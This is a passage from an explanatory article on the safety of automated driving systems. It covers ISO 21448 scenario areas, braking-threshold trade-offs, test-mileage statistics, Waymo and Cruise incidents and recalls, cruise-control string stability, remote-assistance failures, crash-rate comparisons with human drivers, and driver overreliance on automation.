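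The factors in the formula are hard to obtain. Each u_i has to be the chance under that particular condition, since fog that hides a stopped car from the camera also hides it from the driver. λ_i depends on the system as well as the road. Putze and colleagues point out that a car whose route planning favours highways will meet more lorries, so a manufacturer cannot just reuse the numbers from an older system. They also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although it uses the term to define both functional insufficiency and triggering condition. They suggest "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", with hazard defined independently, which at least avoids circular definitions.

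### Known and unknown scenarios

The sum can only include conditions that somebody has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* (Yang, Di and colleagues) draws on a draft of the standard and summarises the goal as reducing the risk from both hazardous areas to an acceptable level. In practice, the work in each area looks roughly like this.

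| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: repeat the tests after each change, to check that the car still copes | Area 2: re-create the scenario, measure the risk, and change or restrict the system |
| Unknown | Area 4: exploration adds these to the known, harmless scenarios | Area 3: search for them, then treat them as known hazards |

Engineers can test known hazards deliberately. They can simulate a low sun, or park a car across a lane on a test track, and repeat the run until they have a decent estimate of h_i. They can't write a test for a scenario that nobody has imagined, so they have to discover unknown hazards through long drives, randomly varied simulations or reports from cars already on sale. Each discovery adds to the list of known hazards, which gets shorter only when a hazard is fixed, so a team whose list is growing may be doing well.

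The areas are only conceptual, and no one can measure how large the unknown, hazardous one is. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can reduce their uncertainty about an open world but never eliminate it. It concludes that manufacturers must keep monitoring their cars in service and, in severe cases, take the fleet off the road until they have a fix.

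### Needless braking and missed vehicles

Some insufficiencies are the price of avoiding others. Emergency braking, as in the Mach-E, acts only on objects whose confidence score reaches a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a car passes 1,000 harmless signs, bridge supports and other roadside objects an hour and mistakes one in 100,000 for a stopped vehicle. Then

1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 needless brakings per hour,

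or one every 100 hours. That may be tolerable in one car, but 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would brake for nothing 1,000 times a day. Real obstacles are far rarer than signs. If the car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 1,000 hours, more than nine in ten of its emergency brakings will be mistakes, even though it judges 99,999 roadside objects out of 100,000 correctly.

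With a stricter threshold, the system mistakes fewer harmless objects for stopped vehicles but misses more real ones. Real scores are less regular, but to illustrate how this trade-off might work, assume that the scores of harmless objects and of stopped vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres six standard deviations apart.

| False alarms per roadside object | Needless brakings | Stopped vehicles missed |
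|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 per hour | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 hours | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 hours | 4.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 10.6% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes. Suppose one needless braking in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash, and an attentive driver fails to compensate for one in ten of the vehicles the system misses. Over a million hours, a threshold that gives one false alarm per 100,000 objects would lead to about 14 crashes, 10 of them from needless braking. A threshold that gives one per million would lead to about 12, nearly all from missed vehicles, so the stricter setting is slightly better.

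But if the driver often looks away and fails to make up for half the missed vehicles, the stricter setting leads to about 54 crashes and the looser one to about 31. The designers therefore cannot choose well without knowing how closely people will watch the road. (Ford's decision that BlueCruise's cruise control should not slow for stationary vehicles at high speed belongs to the same family of choices.)

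Better sensing can reduce both mistakes because it moves the two curves further apart. With the centres seven standard deviations apart, a car with one false alarm per million objects would miss 1.2 per cent of stopped vehicles instead of 10.6 per cent.

### Why rare conditions remain, and what clean miles prove

Test driving reveals the common conditions first. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argues that rare conditions come to dominate the remaining risk. He describes the distribution of surprises on the road as heavy-tailed, meaning that each rare kind hardly ever occurs, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a substantial part of what a fleet encounters.

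Two imaginary road networks show why this matters. On both, a car meets a surprise that it handles badly once every 100 hours on average. The first network has 100 kinds of surprise, each appearing once in 10,000 hours. The second has 100,000 kinds, each appearing once in 10 million hours. A company drives 50,000 hours on each network and perfectly fixes every kind of surprise the first time it appears. The expected share of the risk that remains is e^(−T/m), where *T* is the number of hours driven and *m* is the average number of hours between appearances of any one kind. On the first network that is e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent. On the second it is e^(−0.005), or 99.5 per cent, even though the company has fixed about 500 problems there.

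Real roads presumably have some of each, so early testing brings large improvements and later testing brings smaller ones.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every kind of surprise needs its own fix. A person making a list would count a pickup towed backwards and a boat on a trailer separately, but software that tracks how objects move, whatever they look like, might handle both. How heavy the tail is therefore depends on the system as well as on the road. This is a reason to think that progress can be faster than on the second network, though a manufacturer still can't tell from it which surprises the car will handle.

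Long distances without an accident are also weaker evidence than they seem. If events occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−rN). This falls to 5 per cent when rN = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. So *N* event-free miles rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above

r = 3/N.

An annex to ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning to set the length of a test. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), matching the average driver in Germany would mean fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that takes 300,000 hours without an accident, or about 34 years for one car driving day and night. Demonstrating a target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

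The largest fleets are now approaching such distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, had data from 170 million driverless miles by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). If a type of event had never occurred in that distance, the bound on its rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles.

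The standard's annex describes a way to reduce test hours by testing for hazardous behaviour instead of harm. If society tolerates one injury in 100 million hours, and one hazardous behaviour in 1,000 ends in an injury, the car may behave hazardously once in 100,000 hours. Showing this takes 300,000 hours without hazardous behaviour, instead of 300 million hours without an injury. The reduction depends entirely on the figure of one in 1,000. Putze and colleagues object that the annex treats such fractions as known from field data, even though they can change with the system under test.

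The bound also assumes that the car and its roads stay the same. But companies update their software and move into new cities, so miles driven with last year's version on other streets are only indirect evidence about this year's version. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place.

### A towed pickup and a flooded road

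On 11 December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix, Arizona, came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the pickup was being towed improperly, facing backwards and at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The taxi hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Neither taxi was carrying passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

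Waymo said the software mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The company did not describe the error in more detail. The software plausibly relied too much on the usual rule that a vehicle travels roughly the way it faces. That reliance would be the functional insufficiency, and the badly towed pickup was the triggering condition.

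Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. In February it filed a recall for the old software, which its cars no longer used. KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* put the number of vehicles at up to 444. The fleet had driven a little over 10 million miles without a human driver. If none of those miles had produced such a collision before that December day, the 3/N bound on the collision rate would have been roughly three per 10 million miles. Two then happened within minutes, but they were hardly independent, since one tow truck had driven past two cars with the same weakness.

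A 2026 recall also began with an unusual road condition, but the car made a different error. On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, that the flood swept the taxi away, and that crews recovered it four days later. On 4 April, another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

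In San Antonio the car detected the danger but responded too weakly, whereas in Phoenix the software wrongly predicted what an object would do. Slowing without stopping is sensible for a shallow puddle, so the problem may resemble setting the braking threshold, since a car that stops for too little water blocks traffic and one that drives into too much can float.

The remedies also acted on different factors in the sum. The 2023 correction was meant to lower h, the chance that the car behaves hazardously when it meets such a pickup. In 2026 Waymo first lowered λ, using weather controls and map changes from the day of the flood to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall. Avoiding these roads is quick to arrange and does not require the car to judge the depth of water. However, it means fewer trips, and it fails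 if water arrives somewhere that neither the weather controls nor the map has marked.

### Leaving the operational design domain undetected

Such a restriction narrows the operational design domain, and it helps only if the car, or somebody at the company, can tell where the domain ends. It is usually easy to check whether the car is on a motorway by comparing its satellite position with a map. Fog, glare and new roadworks are harder because the car has to sense them, often with the same cameras that fog and glare impair.

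Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analyse such a case for a hands-off Level 2 feature. The feature is meant for divided highways with clear markings, and perception software checks whether the car is on one. If the software wrongly finds that the conditions are met, the feature switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel on a road that needs manual steering, though no part has broken. Their analysis under ISO 26262 gave this function no special safety requirement, because at Level 2 the driver remains responsible for control. Under ISO 21448, however, they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. They recommend checking the road conditions with several different types of sensor, and using an activation rule that errs towards keeping the feature off. Such a rule will also keep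 it off on some suitable roads.

Tesla's camera-based system, which the company calls Full Self-Driving although it is a Level 2 feature, has a function that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust degrades the view. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The regulator also found that in each case the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility can thus both hide the obstacle and prevent the warning, since a car hidden by fog may look much the same to a camera as an empty road. Jalopnik counts nine incidents, including the death of a pedestrian, and reports that a later update to the warning function would have affected only three. Because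 these cases came to light through crashes, they can't show how often the warning works. NHTSA had not finished its analysis.

Roadworks can cause an undetected exit in clear weather because they change the road without changing the map. In April 2026, Waymo taxis in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise the zones better, and also to slow the car whenever it detected that it might already be inside one. The second measure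 is useful because it doesn't depend on detecting the exit when it happens.

It was not enough, and in November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. By then California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company had stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

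Even if the Waymo cars had detected the boundary of their domain perfectly, they would probably still have hit the towed pickup. Designers exclude from a domain only the conditions they think of, and there is no sign that anyone at Waymo had thought of a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

If a Level 3 system does not detect that it has left its operational design domain, it also issues no takeover request. The user may be reading and is not responsible for noticing a bank of fog, because fog is not an evident vehicle failure. It may therefore go unnoticed until the user happens to look up.

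## Interactions with other road users, other automated vehicles and remote staff

Unlike fog, other drivers, other automated cars and the staff who help driverless taxis remotely change their behaviour in response to an automated car. Because they all respond to one another, a small error can grow as it passes between them, even if each response is reasonable on its own. This growth is simplest to describe mathematically for cars in a single lane.

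### How a small slowdown grows along a line of cars

When all the cars in a line on a motorway are using adaptive cruise control, light braking at the front may become hard braking at the back. If the first car slows slightly, the second takes a moment to respond, and the gap between them shrinks. To restore the gap, the second car has to drive slower than the first for a while. The third car then has to respond to a larger slowdown than the second did, and so on down the line. Engineers call the line *string stable* if a speed disturbance does not grow from car to car.

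Whether it grows depends on the rule that each car follows. A common model is

acceleration = k1(gap − τv) + k2(speed difference).

Here v is the car's own speed, τ is the time gap in seconds that it tries to keep, and the speed difference is the speed of the car ahead minus v. The constant k1 sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k2 sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. (Real systems also keep a few metres at a standstill, but a constant distance drops out of the calculation.)

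Now let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall in a regular wave of size U, at ω radians per second. The follower's speed settles into a wave of the same frequency, with size V. The gap changes at a rate equal to the speed difference, so differentiating the rule once leaves an equation in the two speeds alone. Solving it gives

(V/U)² = (k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1τ + k2)²ω²).

The line is string stable if V is no larger than U at any frequency, which means that the bottom of the fraction must be at least as large as the top. Multiplying out, cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by ω² leaves

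ω² + k1²τ² + 2k1k2τ − 2k1 ≥ 0.

Very slow waves, for which ω² is close to zero, are the hardest case. Dropping ω² and dividing by k1 gives the condition

k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2.

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a general criterion for rules of this kind, and it leads to the same result.

For a car with k1 = 0.05, k2 = 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is 0.1125 + 0.6, or about 0.71, so the line of cars is unstable. Speed waves with a period longer than about 25 seconds grow as they pass down the line. The fastest-growing waves have a period of about 39 seconds and grow by 18 per cent at each car, so a wave of 2 km/h at the front becomes one of about 6 km/h after seven cars and 24 km/h after fifteen. An engineer who tests one such car behind a leader at constant speed will not detect this instability, because the car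 always settles back to its set gap.

To be stable with the same k1 and k2, the car would need a time gap of about 3.5 seconds, which at 110 km/h means 107 metres instead of 46. Other drivers would keep moving into that space, and the road would carry fewer cars. A maker could instead keep the 1.5 seconds and raise k2 to about 0.63, but the car would then react much more sharply to small changes of speed ahead and to errors in its own radar readings. Korbmacher and colleagues think that manufacturers have put comfort in the individual car first, which makes their systems slow to respond.

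### Road tests of cruise control

The control software in commercial cars is secret, so researchers have to infer its behaviour from how the cars move. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, drove seven 2018 models from two makes behind a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted the rule above, with a sensor delay added, to each car's movements at its shortest and longest gap settings. All seven cars were string unstable at both settings.

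Putting their constants into the simpler condition, without the delay, gives values between 0.30 and 0.89, all well short of 2.

| Car and gap setting | k1 | k2 | τ (seconds) | k1τ² + 2k2τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car G, shortest | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.549 | 0.30 |
| Car A, shortest | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.819 | 0.59 |
| Car A, longest | 0.012 | 0.167 | 2.054 | 0.74 |
| Car D, longest | 0.022 | 0.221 | 1.853 | 0.89 |

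The group then lined up seven copies of car A, at the shortest setting, behind a lead car at 50 mph. The lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, and the 6 mph dip grew to 25 mph by the end of the line. The last car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and the system handed control back to the driver. A simulation with the fitted constants had underestimated the slowdown, predicting that this car would slow only to about 33 mph.

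String instability mostly concerns traffic researchers because it causes jams, but it also makes the handover at the back of the line a safety problem. The last driver had to take over during the sharpest slowdown, with six cars between them and its cause. In some of the simulated lines, the gap between two cars shrank to zero. Gunter and colleagues warn against treating this as a prediction of real crashes, because their simulation left out emergency braking.

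Other tests gave mostly similar results. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, a trial of five cars from four manufacturers at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden found response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds and clear signs of instability. A trial of ten cars at ZalaZONE in Hungary had the same result. Another team drove seven cars in convoy on public roads for almost 500 km and found that lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked a collision. The cars in these tests date from 2019 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about software on sale today.

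It is less clear that people do better. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed the Swedish and Hungarian data and found manual driving mostly stable, with 87.5 per cent of estimates below the threshold. But in a 2008 Japanese experiment, 22 people drove round a circular track at an even speed until a jam formed without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues did not compare their cars with human drivers, and they acknowledge that cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

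A line of cars can be stable even if some of the cars are not. The growth factors of successive cars multiply, so a car that shrinks a wave to 85 per cent of its size roughly cancels one that enlarges it by 18 per cent. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a ring-track test with 21 vehicles in which a single car, running a controller with a long time gap, noticeably smoothed the traffic. Because the growth of a wave depends on all the cars in the line and each manufacturer controls only its own, responsibility for the hazard is hard to assign.

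### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Some driverless taxis can contact *remote assistance* when their software is uncertain what to do. Remote staff answer a question or give advice without steering the vehicle, and driverless taxis don't normally hand control to a person in these situations. The staff's answer may be wrong, so the software has to determine how far to rely on it.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus that stopped to pick up pupils in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus stopped in the right lane of an undivided street, in daylight and clear weather. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

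A school bus had stopped with its stop arms out, and the first vehicle to stop for it was an empty Waymo taxi coming the other way. Three cars going the same way as the bus then passed it in the next lane. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before an answer came, another car passed the bus, going the same way as the taxi. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the taxi followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

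NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account does not explain why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor picture, or may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the signals were off. The taxi's first response was correct, but it changed that response after a check presumably meant to make it safer.

If the agent's answer always overrides the car's own judgement, the final decision is only as reliable as the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless cars stop for 10,000 buses with active signals and query an agent about each one, and that agents wrongly answer "No" for one in 500. The cars will pass 20 of those buses illegally. Cars that waited for the arms to fold would pass none, but they might stand for a long time beside a parked bus whose lights they had misread. A designer could let the agent's answer make the car more cautious immediately, but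 require stronger evidence before the car becomes less cautious.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo had already recalled its software a month earlier because its cars were passing school buses, but it gave a different cause then. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This feature had been present for some time without causing the problem. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and deployed it widely in mid-September.

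With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. That response, which is sensible when a bus is about to pull out, is dangerous when children are crossing. As in the BlueCruise crashes, each function could have passed its own tests.

Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September and linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. It corrected the software between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company knew of no resulting collisions and pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they drove past. That lowers the risk, but a child who steps out from in front of a bus may be hidden until very late.

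An incident in Atlanta had prompted NHTSA to begin investigating before the correction. A Waymo taxi drove along the whole left side of a stopped bus, close to where pupils were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

The incidents continued after the software update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to stop running its cars while pupils were boarding and leaving buses, and said the company refused. The remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer six weeks later. Updating how a car responds to school buses doesn't correct a remote agent who says that the bus has no active signals.

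On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later events. According to its summary, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished updating the fleet. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March 2026.

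The update may have had some effect even though most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so the period afterwards was much longer, and by then schools were watching for Waymo's cars. Incidents per school-day mile would be a fairer measure, but NHTSA's summary does not include that rate. The later incidents do show that the recall did not remove the hazard. Driving past a stopped school bus had at least two causes, and the recall report describes only the one in the software.

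### When many cars ask at once

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had designed its taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo said that the requests came in a burst and that some cars waited a long time for an answer. Stopped taxis added to the congestion at junctions, and the company suspended its service.

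A simple model shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose that 800 taxis are on the road, each sends one request for help every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute to answer. The taxis send 400 requests an hour and 12 agents can answer 720, so the service appears to have ample staff. Then the traffic lights go out. Each taxi now reaches a dark signal every three minutes and requests help at one in five of them, or once per 15 minutes of driving.

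If all 800 taxis kept moving, they would send 3,200 questions an hour. But a waiting taxi sends no new questions, so the system settles with only 180 taxis moving and sending 720 questions an hour. The other 620 are stopped in the road, each waiting about 52 minutes for an answer.

Doubling the staff to 24 would still leave 440 taxis waiting. It would help far more to have the cars ask at one dark signal in 50, which reduces the demand to 320 questions an hour, fewer than on a normal day. The cars would then have to cross most dark junctions on their own judgement. (Waymo's real numbers will differ, and so will the size of the queue.)

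The original number of remote staff is adequate as long as cars need help at different times and for different reasons. A power cut causes hundreds of cars to need help at once for the same reason, much as darkness weakened several safeguards together in the BlueCruise crashes. The outage also slows other road users at the junction, so the waiting cars are more of an obstacle than usual.

### A crash that another driver began

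On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. Then it pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The first impact began with another driver's mistake, and even a very good driver might not have avoided it. The dragging happened because the taxi then moved, whereas a human driver would probably have got out to look. Cruise told NHTSA that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was supposed to clear the lane. Clearing the lane is a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre when another car has scraped the door, because a stationary car in traffic could be hit again, but it is very dangerous when somebody is under the car.

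Whether a car should pull over or stay in its lane after a collision depends on how likely it is that someone is trapped underneath. As a rough illustration, suppose that staying in the lane until help arrives carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious second crash, and that moving with a person underneath always causes serious injury. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. Software that has just misread a collision is unlikely to be able to rule out a trapped person that reliably. Cruise responded by making the car stay where it was in more cases after a collision.

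Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, say this crash and Uber's in Tempe were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. They also warn that such prominent cases may not represent how these vehicles usually crash. Finding out how they usually crash requires a comparison of rates.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. The latest peer-reviewed one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's crashes with human drivers' police-reported crashes across eleven crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper from the same research programme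 covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with a reported injury, but only a 55 per cent lower rate of police-reported crashes.

Waymo keeps a similar comparison up to date on its website, but the comparison is not peer reviewed. By June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles. The expected numbers below are for an average human driver over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals are rough, calculated from the number of Waymo crashes alone as if the human rate were known exactly.

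| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human rate is the less certain side of the comparison because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this adjustment, the expected number would be about 696 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the other two outcomes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those outcomes than they should.

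The study by Teoh and colleagues is a useful check because it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. This avoids counting every minor scrape against the driverless cars, but it relies on their judgement. The study is a preprint submitted to a journal.

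The resulting count was 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles (Carrier Management, 2026). This rate was 68 per cent below the human rate, with an interval of about 59 to 75 per cent by the same rough method. The insurers' estimate is lower than Waymo's, but it covers a broader class of crashes over an earlier period, so the two are compatible.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The newspaper also reports that driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Airbag deployments depend less on how many people are in the vehicle, and they fell by about as much as injuries did. The results also don't cover other companies' vehicles or the Level 1 and 2 features in private cars.

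Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller in crashes that depend heavily on what other road users do. Its injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, and its single-vehicle injury crashes were 97 per cent below. The reduction was 48 per cent for front-to-rear crashes and 59 per cent for secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision. A driverless car can brake early and gently, but whether it is hit from behind also depends on whether the driver following it is paying attention. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars drove into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

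These figures are good evidence that Waymo's taxis crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they run, but they can't show whether the interactions described here are under control. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone, or blocking a junction during a power cut, adds nothing to the crash count. Rare harm would also have little effect on the comparison with human drivers. If some new interaction caused one serious-injury crash per 100 million miles, Waymo's count over 271 million miles would rise from three to about six, and the reduction against human drivers would still be about 90 per cent.

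## Why drivers overestimate automation and watch less

The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road all the time, although on most trips the car needs no help. On the first few trips, the driver keeps both hands near the wheel and nothing goes wrong. The driver comes to trust the car a little more and glances at a message. Nothing goes wrong then either, partly because a few seconds of inattention on an empty motorway rarely matter in any car. As the glances get longer, the driver misses some of the small errors, such as a wobble where the lane markings have faded, that would have shown where the system is weak. Noticing fewer errors makes the driver trust the car still more. This loop can end in *overreliance*, depending on automation more than its abilities warrant.

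Watching less can greatly increase a driver's chance of missing every error the car makes. If a car makes a small, harmless error on one trip in 50, a driver who always watches has a 13 per cent chance of noticing no errors in 100 trips. The chance is 37 per cent for a driver who watches half the time and 61 per cent for one who watches a quarter of the time. The least attentive driver is therefore the most likely to think that the car is perfect, even though all three cars are equally good.

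### What a hundred uneventful trips prove

Errors that require the driver to step in are rarer, so experience is an even worse guide to them. If one trip in 500 needs an intervention, the chance of seeing none in 100 trips is

(1 − 1/500)^100 ≈ 0.82.

At two trips a day, about four in five drivers will use the system for seven weeks without having to intervene. More than a third will still not have had to intervene after 500 trips.

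The 3/N bound for event-free miles applies here too. With 95 per cent confidence, a hundred trips without an intervention rule out only intervention rates above about 3 in 100, fifteen times the true rate in this example. Few people reason like that about their own car. The trips are also a poor sample, because most may follow the same commute in similar light. A driver who has crossed the same stretch of motorway a hundred times may still know very little about what the car does in fog.

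Better automation makes it harder for drivers to learn from experience how often they need to intervene. If a car needs one intervention in 5,000 trips, 98 per cent of drivers see none in their first hundred. Whether they are safer than in a less reliable car depends on how much less they watch. If a car needs an intervention once in 500 trips and drivers miss one in 100 of these, a miss happens once in 50,000 trips. If the improved car needs one only once in 5,000 trips but drivers miss one in ten, the rate of misses is the same, and the tenfold improvement has not made driving safer. The two effects may not cancel exactly, and a large enough improvement in the car will outweigh almost any loss of attention, but an engineer can't estimate the benefit from the car's error rate alone.

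### Belief, attention and expectation

People often use "over-trust" for several different errors. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, separate trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behaviour. They define over-trust as trusting the system with a task it cannot do. By this definition, a driver's same trust in the system can be justified on one road and excessive on the next.

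Their examples mostly concern mistaken beliefs about what the car can do, which better information could in principle correct. A driver may think that adaptive cruise control will brake as hard as an emergency braking system, although it is designed for comfort. A driver who does not know that lane keeping depends on a camera may use it where the lane markings have worn away.

A driver can also know the system's limits and still fail to keep watching. After forty minutes on an empty motorway, the driver's thoughts drift, and explaining the system again won't help much.

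A driver can also watch the road without expecting to act, and a cabin camera would still record that driver as attentive. For example, the driver may see a stopped car ahead and wait for the automation to brake, as it has for every other car that day. By the time the driver realises that it will not brake, there may be too little road left to stop.

### The early arguments about supervising machines

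Psychologists described these problems long before Level 2 cars existed. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) apply this research to cars and argue that it predicted the fatal Level 2 crashes. Both had studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations.

The idea of *leftover allocation* comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983). Designers automate every task that technology permits and leave the rest to the person, whether or not people are good at it. At Level 2, the driver's remaining tasks include supervising the system, noticing situations it cannot handle and taking over at once. The driver has very little to do for long periods and then suddenly has too much.

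Endsley and Kiris described in 1995 how a person who watches a process instead of controlling it loses track of its state, and is then "out of the loop" when it needs a human decision. Later researchers distinguished three states for driving. A driver who controls the car and monitors the road is *in the loop*, a driver who only monitors is *on the loop*, and one who does not monitor is *out of the loop*, even with both hands on the wheel. These states form a continuum, so a driver can move gradually between them.

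Canellas and Haga cite Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for *automation bias*, the tendency to disregard contrary information, or not look for it, once an automated system has given an answer. If a car keeps a steady speed towards a dark shape, the driver may take this as a sign that the shape is harmless. Parasuraman and Riley also described the opposite error, *disuse*, in which people neglect useful automation, often because it has raised too many false alarms. A manufacturer that tries to prevent overreliance with constant warnings may therefore lead drivers to switch the system off.

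Canellas and Haga conclude from nearly seventy years of research that designers should not rely on human supervision in complex, safety-critical settings unless they explicitly account for what the human needs. They also say people cannot sustain monitoring for extended periods, though the experimental evidence for this is more mixed.

### Laboratory and test-track experiments

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether reliable automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. In an experiment designed with cockpit work in mind, volunteers supervised an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability detected substantially fewer failures than those with varying reliability. The researchers called the effect "complacency" and described their results as the first empirical evidence of its effects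 on performance.

The effect appeared only when the volunteers had other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. This is evidence against the claim that people simply can't monitor, which matters because monitoring is officially a Level 2 driver's main job. But it may not reassure a carmaker. Drivers bring their own second task, usually a phone. They may also wait months for one failure, whereas an experimenter has to make the system fail fairly often to measure detection.

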